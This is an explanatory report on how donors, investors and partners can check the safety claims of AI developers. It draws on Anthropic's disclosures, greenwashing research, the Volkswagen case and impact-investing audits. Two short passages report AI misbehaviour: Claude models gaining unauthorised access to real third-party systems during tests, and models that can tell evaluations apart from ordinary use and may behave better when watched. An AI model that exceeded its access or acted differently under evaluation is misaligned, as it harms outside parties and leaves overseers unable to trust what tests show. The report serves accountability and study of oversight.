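# How funders can verify the safety claims of AI developers they back

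## What are funders asked to believe, and why is it hard to check?

AI developers, the companies and non-profits that train advanced AI models, raise money from donors, foundations, venture funds, corporate partners and shareholders. Many of these funders care, for different reasons, how likely a developer's models are to cause serious harm. Developers respond with safety claims, which are statements about what they do, spend, decide or achieve to keep their AI from causing harm. These claims may appear in grant applications, investor pitches, published policies or stock prospectuses, and funders often have little evidence for them besides the developer's word.

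The vocabulary for checking claims comes largely from auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true and "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a model or an organisation, whether or not anyone has made a claim about them. A verifier may confirm that a developer ran a test without learning whether the test was any good. An audit is a systematic examination by an independent party with access to non-public information, ending in a stated conclusion. Assurance is how much confidence that conclusion justifies, which depends on how much the auditor had to take on trust.

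Greenwashing means using false, vague or selective claims to make an organisation look better for the environment than it is. Safetywashing is the same practice applied to AI safety, and it doesn't require a lie. For example, a developer might truthfully publicise its safety team but give that team no say over what it releases.

### What each funder is buying

A donor or foundation makes a grant to reduce risk. It gets no share of the profits, so if the safety claim behind the grant is false, it may get nothing in return.

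A venture fund invests for returns, and safety matters to it mainly where it affects the price of the fund's stake. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note on the developer of the Claude models, illustrates what such an investor considers. The analysts attribute Anthropic's advantage to its coding tool, which has $2.5 billion in annual recurring revenue and 54% of enterprise coding, and to how costly it would be for customers to switch.

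A corporate partner buys access to models that it can resell or build into its own products, and it may accept very little control over the developer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock offering, describes a class of shares with almost no voting rights whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". Public shareholders became funders on November 19, 2026, when the offering raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

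Real funders have a mix of these motives, but all of them can gain from a safety claim that people believe, even if it is false, so they are poorly placed to check it neutrally. A venture fund profits by selling its stake for more than it paid. If buyers will pay extra for a developer with a reputation for safety, the fund gains even when the reputation is undeserved, provided it sells before anyone finds out. A corporate partner that sells the developer's models to its own customers has a similar interest. Even a foundation would rather not tell its board that its largest grant paid for a testing programme with little substance.

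It isn't settled whether markets pay extra for safety. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* raised the possibility of a premium valuation for Anthropic's approach. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the opposite possibility, that some investors might mark the stock down because Anthropic has a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests against a public benefit. Even if markets do pay extra, a false claim hurts whoever still holds the stake when an accident or a lawsuit exposes it, so a funder that cannot sell soon has more reason to check it.

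Public offerings add a legal penalty for misstatement. The State of AI, a news site, argued that talking about existential risk had carried little risk for Anthropic and been commercially useful, whereas managers are legally liable for statements in a prospectus. That liability matters, but it protects people who buy the stock from losing money on it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing had little on the risks to everyone else, which are the ones a donor cares about. Filing a prospectus also doesn't verify its claims. The cover carries a notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, has not ruled on the document's accuracy or adequacy.

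### Five kinds of safety claim

What a funder can check depends on the kind of claim, because each kind leaves different records in different hands.

| Kind of claim | Typical wording | Record that would confirm it | Who holds the record | What an outsider can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conduct | "We test before release" | Dated test logs and transcripts | The developer's research staff | Summaries that the developer publishes |
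| Resources | "We spend this much on safety" | Ledgers, payroll, logs of computing use | The developer's finance and infrastructure staff | Very little |
| Governance | "An independent body can stop us" | Charter, trust agreement, board minutes | The developer and its lawyers; public registries for some charters | The formal powers, seldom their use |
| Conditional promise | "We will pause if X happens" | The dated promise, the evidence on X, the decision that followed | The developer, and sometimes its rivals | The promise |
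| Outcome | "The risk is low" | No single record; an argument from many | Mostly the developer | The conclusion and an edited argument |

The examples below all come from Anthropic. It has published a safety framework (a policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them), risk reports and a prospectus, so outsiders can compare its claims with these documents.

**Conduct.** Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), promises "systematic alignment assessments", meaning tests of how Claude tends to behave. Transcripts of the tests would confirm that Anthropic runs them, but there are a great many transcripts, and even the people who hold them can misread what happened. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration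 had connected supposedly sealed simulations to the open internet. Staff had found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that they then found a batch the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. They widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

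For about seven months, the developer was wrong about its own tests even though it held every relevant record. A funder without the transcripts could not have known. The missing batch came to light when staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models.

Knowing what a developer did may not settle whether its safety claim is true either. In its framework, Anthropic promises to maintain classifier guards, which are filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company disclosed in August 2026 that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without those bioweapon filters over eleven months. The framework allows exemptions for trusted users, so whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on who the contractors were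 and what controls applied to them. Those records are also inside the company.

**Resources.** The same framework commits Anthropic to "resource and complete" ambitious research projects on security but gives no amount. Even a funder with full access to the accounts could not refute that claim, since almost any sum would satisfy it. OpenAI's 2023 pledge to safety research did name a share of its computing power. Even with a number, someone has to decide what counts as safety spending. A filter that stops misuse also makes a product easier to sell, so two honest accountants could classify its cost differently. Published accounts don't resolve this, because US accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development expense but not the part spent on safety.

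Outsiders can see more of a developer's governance. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is run by trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's S-1 filing, the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove a majority of the board. On most other shareholder votes, a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the voting power. After a close reading of the filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust can stop the company only while the founders and employees let it. A funder can work this out from public documents, but can't learn from them whether the trustees have ever opposed management, because that would be in board minutes and private correspondence.

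**Conditional promises** need two checks, whether the condition was met and whether the developer then did what it promised. The condition can be very hard to judge. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI that automates research. Models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling the rate is a bigger change than it sounds because the gains multiply. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the effective scale of AI training grows ninefold. At twice that rate, two years of growth happen in one, and the scale grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

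In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators with extensive non-public data agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. They also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but they did not reach a firmer conclusion, despite having much more access than most funders will have.

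A developer can also change its commitments. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment, along with the company's unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Some of its commitments now apply only where it is confident that competitors are doing the same. Even if Anthropic's reasoning is sound, this condition makes verification harder, because part of the record that would show whether such a commitment is in force belongs to other companies.

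Donors care most about outcomes, which no record can confirm. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 at "very low but not negligible". That is a judgement about events that have not happened, based on tests, monitoring and an argument connecting them. A reviewer can assess the argument. METR (2026) did so for a related Anthropic claim, that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and did not think the company's report adequately supported it, though the claim may still be true.

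Funders who want to judge the argument for themselves will find much of it missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it said this evidence could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but it leaves funders relying on METR's word instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement but not the same as seeing the evidence.

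### How the careful developer loses out

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a deal knows relevant facts that the other doesn't. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, while outsiders often don't. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) think this opacity makes it "difficult or impossible" to assess whether self-reported safety claims are accurate.

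The standard example is the used car, from a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof. As *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) retells it, a buyer who cannot trust the seller's account of the car does not buy it, even when the car is good. Similarly, a funder who cannot trust a developer's safety claims may not fund its safety work, even when the work is good.

Suppose two developers, Careful and Careless, both tell a foundation that they test every model for dangerous abilities before release. Careful spends $20 million on the tests, while Careless spends $1 million on a superficial version. The foundation would add $30 million to a grant for real testing and nothing for the superficial version, but the two applications look the same. If it guesses that half the developers who make this claim are careful, it offers $15 million, half of what real testing is worth to it. Careless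 makes $14 million at that price, but Careful would lose $5 million and does better not to apply. Without Careful, a smaller share of the applicants are careful, so the foundation lowers its offer and the next careful developer leaves.

The foundation values real testing at $30 million, so its offer covers the $20 million cost only if at least two thirds of claimants are careful. Below that share, the offer falls towards zero and real testing goes unfunded, even though the foundation values it at $10 million more than it costs. That $10 million is also the most it would be worth paying, per developer, for a check that reliably distinguished careful developers from careless ones.

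This process is adverse selection, in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad drive the good ones out of the market. Brundage and colleagues, who advocate auditing as the remedy, expect it in AI because responsible developers spend more on safety, while less cautious ones can make similar claims for less money. The collapse need not be complete, because developers have other reasons to test, such as law and conscience, and some would continue at a loss. A related problem, moral hazard, begins after the money arrives. A developer that was careful when it applied can cut its testing later, and the funder may not notice.

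Even partial disclosure seems to help. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided how much to rely on AI systems drawn from a pool that included bad ones. They relied on AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. Partial disclosure markedly improved the results by steering people away from the bad systems. But participants also adjusted over time, and funders may not get that practice because a careless developer can go years without a visible accident.

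In the model in *AI Governance through Markets* (2025), worse information can make an investor either more or less averse to risk than their baseline. Some investors hold back from sound projects, while others put too much into risky ones because they see nothing alarming.

### True claims that tell a funder nothing

A funder may learn very little even from confirming that a claim is true. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking what a developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. The paper's example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions of which experts with doctorates answer only 65% correctly. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. But developers have cited such scores as proof of graduate-level reasoning in general, which the test largely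 does not support.

A safety claim can be true but uninformative. A developer can truthfully say "We test before release" even if it ran one test on the afternoon before launch and ignored the result. An auditor could verify that statement, and the funder would know no more about the danger than before. Other claims are too vague to audit, because no finding could show whether a developer "takes safety seriously".

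Some promises are more useful. In its framework, Anthropic also promises to build an internal team that is better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to report flaws through its bug bounty programmes. One could compare how many each group finds over the same period. A funder would still want to know how skilled the outsiders were, since the promise is easy to keep if they are weak.

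## What does research on greenwashing show about unchecked claims?

For decades, companies have told buyers and investors how green they are, mostly without anyone checking. Delmas and Burbano (2011), in *The Drivers of Greenwashing*, sort companies by their environmental performance and how much they say about it. Companies with good or bad records may boast or keep quiet, so how much a company says is a poor guide to what it does.

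Some greenwashing relies on vague wording, such as "eco-friendly", that nobody can disprove. In selective disclosure, a company makes only true statements but leaves out unfavourable facts. Delmas and Burbano give the example of General Electric, which advertised its environmental work while lobbying against new clean-air rules. A company can also announce a policy and not carry it out, which organisational researchers call decoupling. Westphal and Zajac found that some companies announced share buybacks to please investors and never made them.

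Delmas and Burbano mainly blame weak enforcement for greenwashing. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, listed 37 cases over environmental claims from 1990 to 2000, then none until 2009, when it brought five. The law behind those cases covered advertising for products and services, but not what a company said about its conduct as a whole. Customers and investors also rewarded green claims, and companies copied their rivals. The bank UBS adopted a stronger climate policy after an internal report showed it lagged behind competitors in making public commitments.

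Companies can also greenwash unintentionally. A marketing department may overstate what a product does because it rarely talks to the people who make it. Managers may announce a change they intend to pay for later, then keep putting it off. Delmas and Burbano drew these explanations from existing research in psychology and management and did not test them on greenwashing companies. But if the explanations are right, a founder's sincerity is weak evidence that a safety claim is true.

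### Which companies disclose selectively?

Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, measured selective disclosure from 2004 to 2007 at 4,750 listed companies with headquarters in 45 countries. They used data from Trucost, a firm that estimates environmental damage. For each company, they took the share of relevant indicators (mostly pollutants) that it published and subtracted the share of its total damage that those indicators accounted for.

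The paper's example is a railway that emits 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. If those 22 cause only 51% of the railway's environmental damage and the other five cause the rest, the railway looks more open than it is. Its score is the share of pollutants it reports minus the share of damage they cause, or 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A positive score means that the pollutants a company reports are, on average, less harmful than the ones it leaves out.

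The most environmentally damaging companies were less selective than others. A company one standard deviation worse on environmental damage scored about 0.1 lower on selectivity, which is nearly half a standard deviation. Marquis and colleagues argue that this is because heavy polluters attract scrutiny and have more to lose if someone exposes them. Consistent with this, they found that the pattern was stronger in countries with more environmental groups per person and in countries with stronger civil liberties. Neither factor had a detectable effect on the average company, so activists seem to have made a difference mainly at companies they already had reason to scrutinize.

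Companies listed on a foreign stock exchange, which usually means stricter reporting rules, were also less selective. They averaged −0.106, compared with −0.051 for the rest. Both averages are below zero, so the typical company published the figures that mattered most. That may be because many companies reported little besides their greenhouse gases, which cause most of the damage in energy-intensive industries.

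The study has limits that matter to a funder. A company that published nothing scored zero, the same as one that published everything, although excluding the companies that published nothing hardly changed the results. Trucost also estimated each company's environmental damage largely from its revenue in each of 464 industries and the typical emissions of those industries, rather than measuring its pollution directly. This method can show that a cement maker pollutes more than a bank, but it would probably miss a company that secretly pollutes more than others in its industry.

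### How many green claims fail a check?

Campaigners often say that more than half of green claims in the EU are misleading, which slightly misreads a figure from a study for the European Commission.

For *Environmental claims in the EU* (2020), McGuinn, McNeill and colleagues had evaluators screen 2,921 randomly selected web pages and advertisements across 15 countries. About 35% carried an explicit environmental claim in words or a logo, and 23% carried at least one that the evaluator considered potentially misleading. Legal experts then spent about a day on each of 150 claims and judged 80 (53%) misleading and 61 (about 40%) unsubstantiated. The researchers had chosen those 150 partly because the first evaluators suspected them, and had given less priority to claims backed by official labels, so the 53% doesn't measure how common misleading claims are overall.

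The European Commission's 2023 press release on its proposed law correctly applied the 53% figure to "examined" claims. The Commission's *Green claims* page drops that word and gives 53% as the share of all green claims. *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, a press release from EEB, a federation of environmental groups, repeated "over half" in September 2026. The error may have been unintentional, but it made the problem look better measured than it was.

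For the European Commission's *Screening of websites for 'greenwashing'* (2021), national consumer authorities examined 344 claims that already looked dubious. They had reason to think that 42% were false or deceptive, and in 59% of cases the trader had offered no easily accessible evidence. Because the authorities selected dubious claims, these percentages don't show how common the problems are among green claims in general.

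The kinds of claims the legal experts caught and missed may be more useful to a funder than the percentages. They found a refrigerator advertised as being in the highest energy class when its own label put it one class lower, and "100% recycled" bottles that contained 50% recycled plastic. Twelve of the 80 misleading claims were accurate and supported by evidence, but too vaguely worded. The experts had no technical training in the products. When McGuinn and colleagues checked 31 of the claims against detailed rules for measuring a product's footprint, two that the experts had passed looked misleading. Different experts also reached opposite verdicts on very similar wording. A careful lay reader can catch vague or unsupported claims in a day, but may well miss a false claim backed by plausible documents.

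The EU planned two laws in response. The Empowering Consumers directive, which took effect on September 27, 2026, bans claims such as "green" or "climate neutral" unless the company has evidence, as Gros (2026) reported in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*. The directive also bans unreliable sustainability labels, according to CMS's *The EU Green Claims Directive*. The second law, the Green Claims Directive, would have required an independent verifier to check explicit claims before companies used them.

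That law never passed. According to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*, the Commission announced on June 20, 2025, that it intended to withdraw the proposal, three days before scheduled negotiations. A spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the law could burden about 30 million very small businesses. The Commission dropped it for good on November 4, 2026. The Austrian business chamber WKÖ (2026), whose retail division had expected enormous extra work for shops, welcomed the decision. Companies in the EU now need evidence for their green claims, but no one has to check it before the claims reach the public.

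### Who caught Volkswagen?

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States as clean, and regulators had certified them based on laboratory tests. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road. The council expected diesels sold in America to be clean and hoped to hold them up as an example to Europe.

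The engineers fitted portable analysers to the exhausts and drove the cars through cities, up hills and along motorways. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had met the limit in a laboratory run by California's air regulator.

These readings showed a discrepancy but not its cause. After the engineers published them in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software fix. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that they still emitted too much. In September 2015, with regulators refusing to approve its 2016 diesels, Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised the laboratory test and fully switched on the emission controls only during that test. A modest outside study was enough to find the discrepancy, but getting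 the explanation took a regulator that could keep cars off the market.

Neither raters nor investors had noticed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. About a week before the scandal broke, the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices named the company the leader of its industry, in an assessment that relied heavily on a questionnaire companies filled in themselves. When the scandal broke, Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days. The road-test results had been public for sixteen months by then, although the report did not name the manufacturers.

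In a Columbia Business School article on the Volkswagen scandal, Burbano argued that many corporations take the risk because they think punishment is unlikely and the most profitable can absorb the cost. If Volkswagen reasoned this way, it miscalculated badly, since its costs eventually ran to tens of billions of dollars. Large penalties deter only companies that expect to get caught.

### When funders make the claims

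Researchers have tested some of the claims that funders themselves make. Signatories of the United Nations-backed Principles for Responsible Investment promise to consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues when they invest. Many large investors have to publish their shareholdings, so outsiders can look up what signatories bought.

*Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022) compared the ESG scores of share portfolios held by signatories of the Principles for Responsible Investment with those of other institutions. Outside the United States, signatories held companies with better scores. American signatories' scores were at best similar to those of other institutions, and were worse if the signatory had recently underperformed, served retail clients or joined late. The companies that American signatories bought did not improve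 their scores afterwards, which is evidence against the defence that an investor's score is low because it buys badly behaved companies to reform them.

*Analyzing Active Fund Managers' Commitment to ESG* (Kim and Yoon, 2023) found that actively managed American mutual funds attracted a lot of new money after signing the UN Principles for Responsible Investment, but their ESG scores did not improve on average. Raters often disagree about ESG scores, so the study is weak evidence about any single fund. Its averages are still fairly strong evidence against the idea that an investor's public commitment predicts what it will do. An AI developer's later funders should be similarly cautious about relying on an earlier backer's reputation for caring about safety.

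DWS, an asset manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, is an example of decoupling inside a funder. DWS reported that €459 billion of the assets it managed at the end of 2020 were "ESG integrated", meaning its staff considered ESG issues when choosing them. Desiree Fixler, its head of sustainability until DWS dismissed her in March 2021, said publicly that the company had exaggerated. In its next annual report, DWS used a stricter definition and counted €115 billion of ESG assets.

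In September 2023 DWS's US subsidiary agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) $19 million over misleading statements about its ESG process, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC found that the subsidiary had marketed itself as a leader that followed specific ESG policies, but had not adequately carried out parts of them. In April 2025 prosecutors in Frankfurt fined DWS a further €25 million. They said statements such as its claim that ESG was an integral part of its "DNA" did not match reality.

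Outsiders could not have detected that DWS's analysts were failing to consider ESG issues before the firm bought shares, because its published holdings showed only which shares it owned. The evidence came from an insider, and then from authorities who could demand documents. The German fine came four years after Fixler's dismissal.

### Which findings carry over to AI?

The findings on vague wording apply almost unchanged to AI developers' safety claims. The European lawyers' experience suggests that a funder who discounted vague claims would discard many claims, including some from developers who have real evidence but describe it badly.

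The finding that scrutiny reduces selective disclosure applies less well to AI developers. Environmental groups knew roughly which industries polluted most and could target them. Outsiders have no comparable way to rank AI developers by danger, so they may focus on the most famous developer or the one that publishes most. Delmas and Burbano describe a similar case, in which activists targeted the supermarket chain Safeway over farmed salmon because it had proclaimed itself a good environmental citizen. Critics can hold a developer to a detailed safety framework it has published, but a developer that publishes nothing avoids such criticism even though it may be more dangerous.

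Marquis and colleagues' measure also needs an agreed list of harms with a weight for each, which AI lacks. Trucost could take its weights from research on the cost of pollution. A funder could attempt a rough version using the developer's own framework. Suppose the framework names ten kinds of test and the developer publishes results for eight. If the funder thinks the two missing tests cover half the danger, the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, the same as the railway's. The funder would at least have to ask which two are missing and why. But the weights are the funder's opinion, and the score leaves out any danger missing from the framework.

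The Volkswagen comparison needs the most care, because only some AI claims can be tested as the cars were. The engineers could obtain the cars without the manufacturer's help and measure a physical quantity, nitrogen oxides, against a legal limit. Similarly, if a developer says its public model refuses to help with biological weapons, an outside researcher can test that by questioning the model. But the developer can change a model that runs on its own servers the day after the test, whereas a car in a university garage stays as it was. Models with downloadable weights are closer to the car in this respect.

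Many of the claims that matter most to a donor are about things no outsider can examine, such as the developer's unreleased models, how its staff use them and how well it protects them from theft.

Like Volkswagen's cars, an AI model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from ordinary use much better than chance. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, but a model could pick up this habit in training without anyone at the developer intending it, and the developer could then honestly report its good results. Road testing exposed Volkswagen because it recorded what the cars did in ordinary driving. The nearest equivalent for AI is the record of what models do in ordinary use, and for most models the developer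 holds that record.

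## Can impact-measurement frameworks show whether a developer reduces risk?

Impact investors want their money to do social or environmental good as well as earn a return. They face much the same problem as donors to an AI developer, because the people who report the benefits are usually the ones seeking the money. They have responded with shared definitions, lists of metrics and a requirement for independent checks, all of which AI safety funders could borrow.

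### Five dimensions and a catalogue of metrics

The most widely used definitions of impact come from the Impact Management Project, a forum of investors and companies. According to GO Lab, a research centre at Oxford University, the forum consulted more than 2,000 organisations before settling on five dimensions.

| Dimension | What the investor has to find out | Vaccination charity |
| --- | --- | --- |
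| What | Which outcome changes, for better or worse, and how much it matters to people | Fewer children catch measles |
| Who | Who experiences the change, and how badly off they were before | Children in districts without a clinic |
| How much | How many people, how big a change, for how long | 10,000 children, for many years |
| Contribution | Whether the outcome is better than what would have happened anyway | Leave out children the government would have vaccinated |
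| Risk | How likely the impact is to differ from what the investor expects | The vaccine may spoil on the way |

Contribution is the hardest of these to measure. Evaluators define impact as the outcome people experienced minus the outcome they would probably have experienced if the organisation had not existed. Nobody can observe the second outcome, the counterfactual, so evaluators have to estimate it, ideally from a control group. When a control group is impossible, USAID guidance suggests comparing performance with market benchmarks as a proxy. Buyers of carbon credits call the same problem additionality.

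The Global Impact Investing Network (GIIN) runs IRIS+, a catalogue of metrics with shorter core sets for particular goals. GIIN's *IRIS+ and the Five Dimensions of Impact* (2019) maps these metrics onto the five dimensions. If two charities count vaccinated children in the same way, a funder can compare their counts. But a shared metric doesn't make the counts accurate, and a dishonest organisation can still report on all five dimensions.

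### What does an independent verifier check?

The Operating Principles for Impact Management are meant to add that check. The International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank, launched them in 2019 with 60 signatories managing over $350 billion. Even then, the legal news service Out-Law reported concerns about the strength of the independent verification.

Impact Principles' *Principle 9* (2026) requires each signatory to publish a yearly statement on how its systems align with the principles, and to arrange independent verification at regular intervals. Verifiers typically read policies, interview staff and board members, and follow a sample of investments through the process. They must not have built the systems or written the statement.

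However, the guidance says that verification is not meant to assess the quality or adequacy of the system, the measurement data or the reported results. For example, a verifier can confirm that a fund has a procedure for counting the jobs it creates, and follows it, without checking that the jobs exist. Some verifiers do rate the system's design.

The rules also leave signatories a lot of freedom. The Impact Principles staff reviewed 166 disclosure statements in 2024 and found that 60% of signatories had verification every three years and only 4% had it every year. About three quarters used consultancies and other specialists in impact or ESG, some of which also sell advice on building the systems. Another 6% used their internal audit departments. Only 64% followed the guidance to name their verifier.

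Verifiers' conclusions can be weaker than they sound. KKS Advisors' *Independent Verification Statement to Blue Like an Orange Sustainable Capital* concludes that KKS found no evidence that the fund's disclosure was not fairly stated. Accountants call this kind of negative statement limited assurance. Impact Management Platform's *Verification, assurance and certification* distinguishes it from reasonable assurance, in which the verifier affirms that the information is fairly stated. Verifiers also write their own methods, and GEFI, itself a verifier, warned that differences between methods could undermine the integrity of the process.

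### What BlueMark found, and who hires it

Much of the public data on these checks comes from BlueMark, a verification firm that the impact consultancy Tideline spun off in 2020. By May 2023, BlueMark had produced 42 of the 119 verification statements that signatories had published.

The investor under review usually hires BlueMark. The fund manager Quadria Capital, for example, hired it to issue a statement on Quadria's systems (BlueMark, 2026). Asset allocators, who place money with funds, commissioned some of the other reviews. BlueMark's founding investors were the Rockefeller Foundation and Radicle Impact, and its 2023 client list includes Radicle and a Rockefeller fund. BlueMark says it relied on the accuracy and completeness of the information clients gave it.

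The client list also includes four funds and strategies run by DWS, which later paid penalties over its ESG claims. Those penalties concerned claims about DWS's wider business, while BlueMark had looked at particular funds, so they don't mean that BlueMark missed anything. But someone who saw DWS on the list could easily be more reassured than they should be.

*Making the Mark* (Leijonhufvud, Hackett and Stanislas, 2023) summarises 84 BlueMark verifications, covering 75 investors with $209 billion in impact assets. When considering an investment, 90% of the investors assessed what outcome it would have, 86% assessed how much impact it would have, and 71% assessed who would be affected. Only 55% assessed the risk that the impact would not occur as expected, and 32% assessed whether the company would improve on what would have happened anyway. About a quarter assessed all five.

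Investors were somewhat better at considering their own contribution, as distinct from the company's. Some 68% had a process for predicting it, but only 23% systematically tracked whether the prediction came true. Leijonhufvud and colleagues say the contribution of the money itself is especially hard to measure, because no one can observe what would have happened without it, the effects take years and companies have other sources of finance.

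These figures have been improving. BlueMark (2024) reported on 111 verifications, in which 75% of investors regularly assessed their likely contribution beforehand. The 23 clients verified more than once had improved, on average, in five of eight practice areas. This is evidence that investors act on a verifier's findings, but it doesn't show that their investments do more good. According to Impact Investor, a news site, BlueMark has also found that many funds rely on easy indicators, which measure outputs (what an organisation produces) more than outcomes (what changes for people). Since most of these investors chose to be verified, the rest of the market is probably worse.

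Good ratings are also useful in marketing. Wellington's *Verifying our impact investing funds* reports that the fund manager earned one of the top two ratings in eight of nine practice areas. A reader could easily mistake those ratings for a measure of how much good the funds do.

### What impact funds put in their contracts

A fund's contracts may be better evidence of its priorities than its public statements, because investors can enforce the contracts. *Contracts with (Social) benefits* (Geczy, Jeffers and colleagues, 2021) examines 207 legal documents from 53 impact funds. About half were agreements between the funds and their investors, and the rest were between the funds and the companies they backed.

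Nearly all the funds (98%) declared a social or environmental purpose, and 94% also accepted at least one specific duty. For example, 72% promised to measure their social impact and 28% to use an outside monitor or reporting system. But only 9% tied the fund manager's pay to impact. The contracts with companies had fewer impact terms. Only 2% tied pay to impact, and 9% gave the fund information rights that covered impact. Leijonhufvud and colleagues report that 31% of investors tied staff pay to impact, but that figure includes funds that merely consider impact in annual performance reviews. Only 7% tied carried interest, the manager's share of the fund's profits, to impact.

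This is surprising because a well-known economic model, published by Holmström and Milgrom in 1991, predicts that when two tasks compete for someone's effort, paying only for the one that is easy to measure makes the other suffer. Most of these funds paid their managers for profit anyway.

Geczy and colleagues suggest that profit and social impact go together in some companies. A company that sells clean energy in rural areas, for example, has to stay in business to cut pollution. In other companies the two can conflict, as when a company has promised to hire people with criminal convictions but might make more money if it stopped. Both situations arise in AI. A filter against misuse can help sell a product, while postponing a profitable release because of a worrying test result costs money. A donor should worry more about whether the second kind of safety work gets done, because the developer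 has a financial incentive to skip it.

The funds relied on oversight rather than paying for impact. Investors had an advisory committee in 94% of the funds, and 80% of the company contracts guaranteed the fund a board seat. Geczy and colleagues argue that this makes sense for a goal that is easier to observe than to measure, since a committee can recognise neglect that no formula would catch. However, only 6% of the funds assigned the committee to review impact. The paper had no data on impact, so we can't tell from it whether any of these terms worked. The funds, most of them small, had also volunteered their contracts.

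### Gavi paid for results and got inflated counts

In the early 2000s, Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, began paying governments $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, based on counts the governments supplied.

*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared official vaccination counts with household surveys, in which interviewers check children's vaccination cards or ask their parents. It covered 51 countries that had received payments from Gavi up to 2006. The official counts implied that these countries had vaccinated 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys implied only 7.4 million. At $20 per additional child, the survey figure would have justified payments of about $150 million, but Gavi had paid $290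 million.

Surveys contain errors too, because parents forget and cards get lost. But even the upper end of the uncertainty range, which ran from 5.7 to 9.2 million, was far below the official figure. The gap between official and survey-based coverage also grew after the payments began, as one would expect if the money encouraged over-reporting. Over-reporting needn't involve fraud, since the payments give a clerk who is unsure whether to count a dose a reason to count it.

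Gavi required an audit before it paid rewards to governments. Auditors visited a sample of districts and clinics, recounted the doses in the written records and compared them with the numbers reported higher up. To pass, a country needed records for at least 80% of the doses it had reported. *The immunization data quality audit* (Ronveaux et al., 2005) reviews the results for 27 countries. In 16 of them, auditors could verify less than 85% of the reported doses, often because clinic forms were missing or disagreed with the district's totals.

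The audits found bad record-keeping, but they compared written records with other written records. A clinic that recorded doses it never gave would have passed. The household surveys caught the problem because they collected data from families instead of relying on the records.

Gavi paid for improvement over a country's starting level, and some of that improvement would have happened without the payments. Even a perfect count of the additional children vaccinated would therefore not have measured Gavi's contribution.

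A funder that paid an AI developer for each misuse attempt it blocked would be repeating Gavi's arrangement, with the developer doing the counting.

### Testing a developer's claim about misuse

Suppose a developer tells a foundation that its safety team lowers the risk of misuse. The team builds filters that stop the developer's model from helping with crime.

The foundation would first have to identify which outcome the team changes, because misuse includes both everyday fraud and an engineered pandemic. Fraud is easier to measure because it is common enough to count. The team's work benefits potential victims, but the foundation can't survey them as researchers surveyed families about vaccines, because most of them have never used the model and couldn't tell whether a fraudster had.

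For "how much", the developer will probably offer the number of requests its filter blocked. This is an output, and it could rise because the filter improved, because more criminals tried the model, or because the filter started blocking innocent customers.

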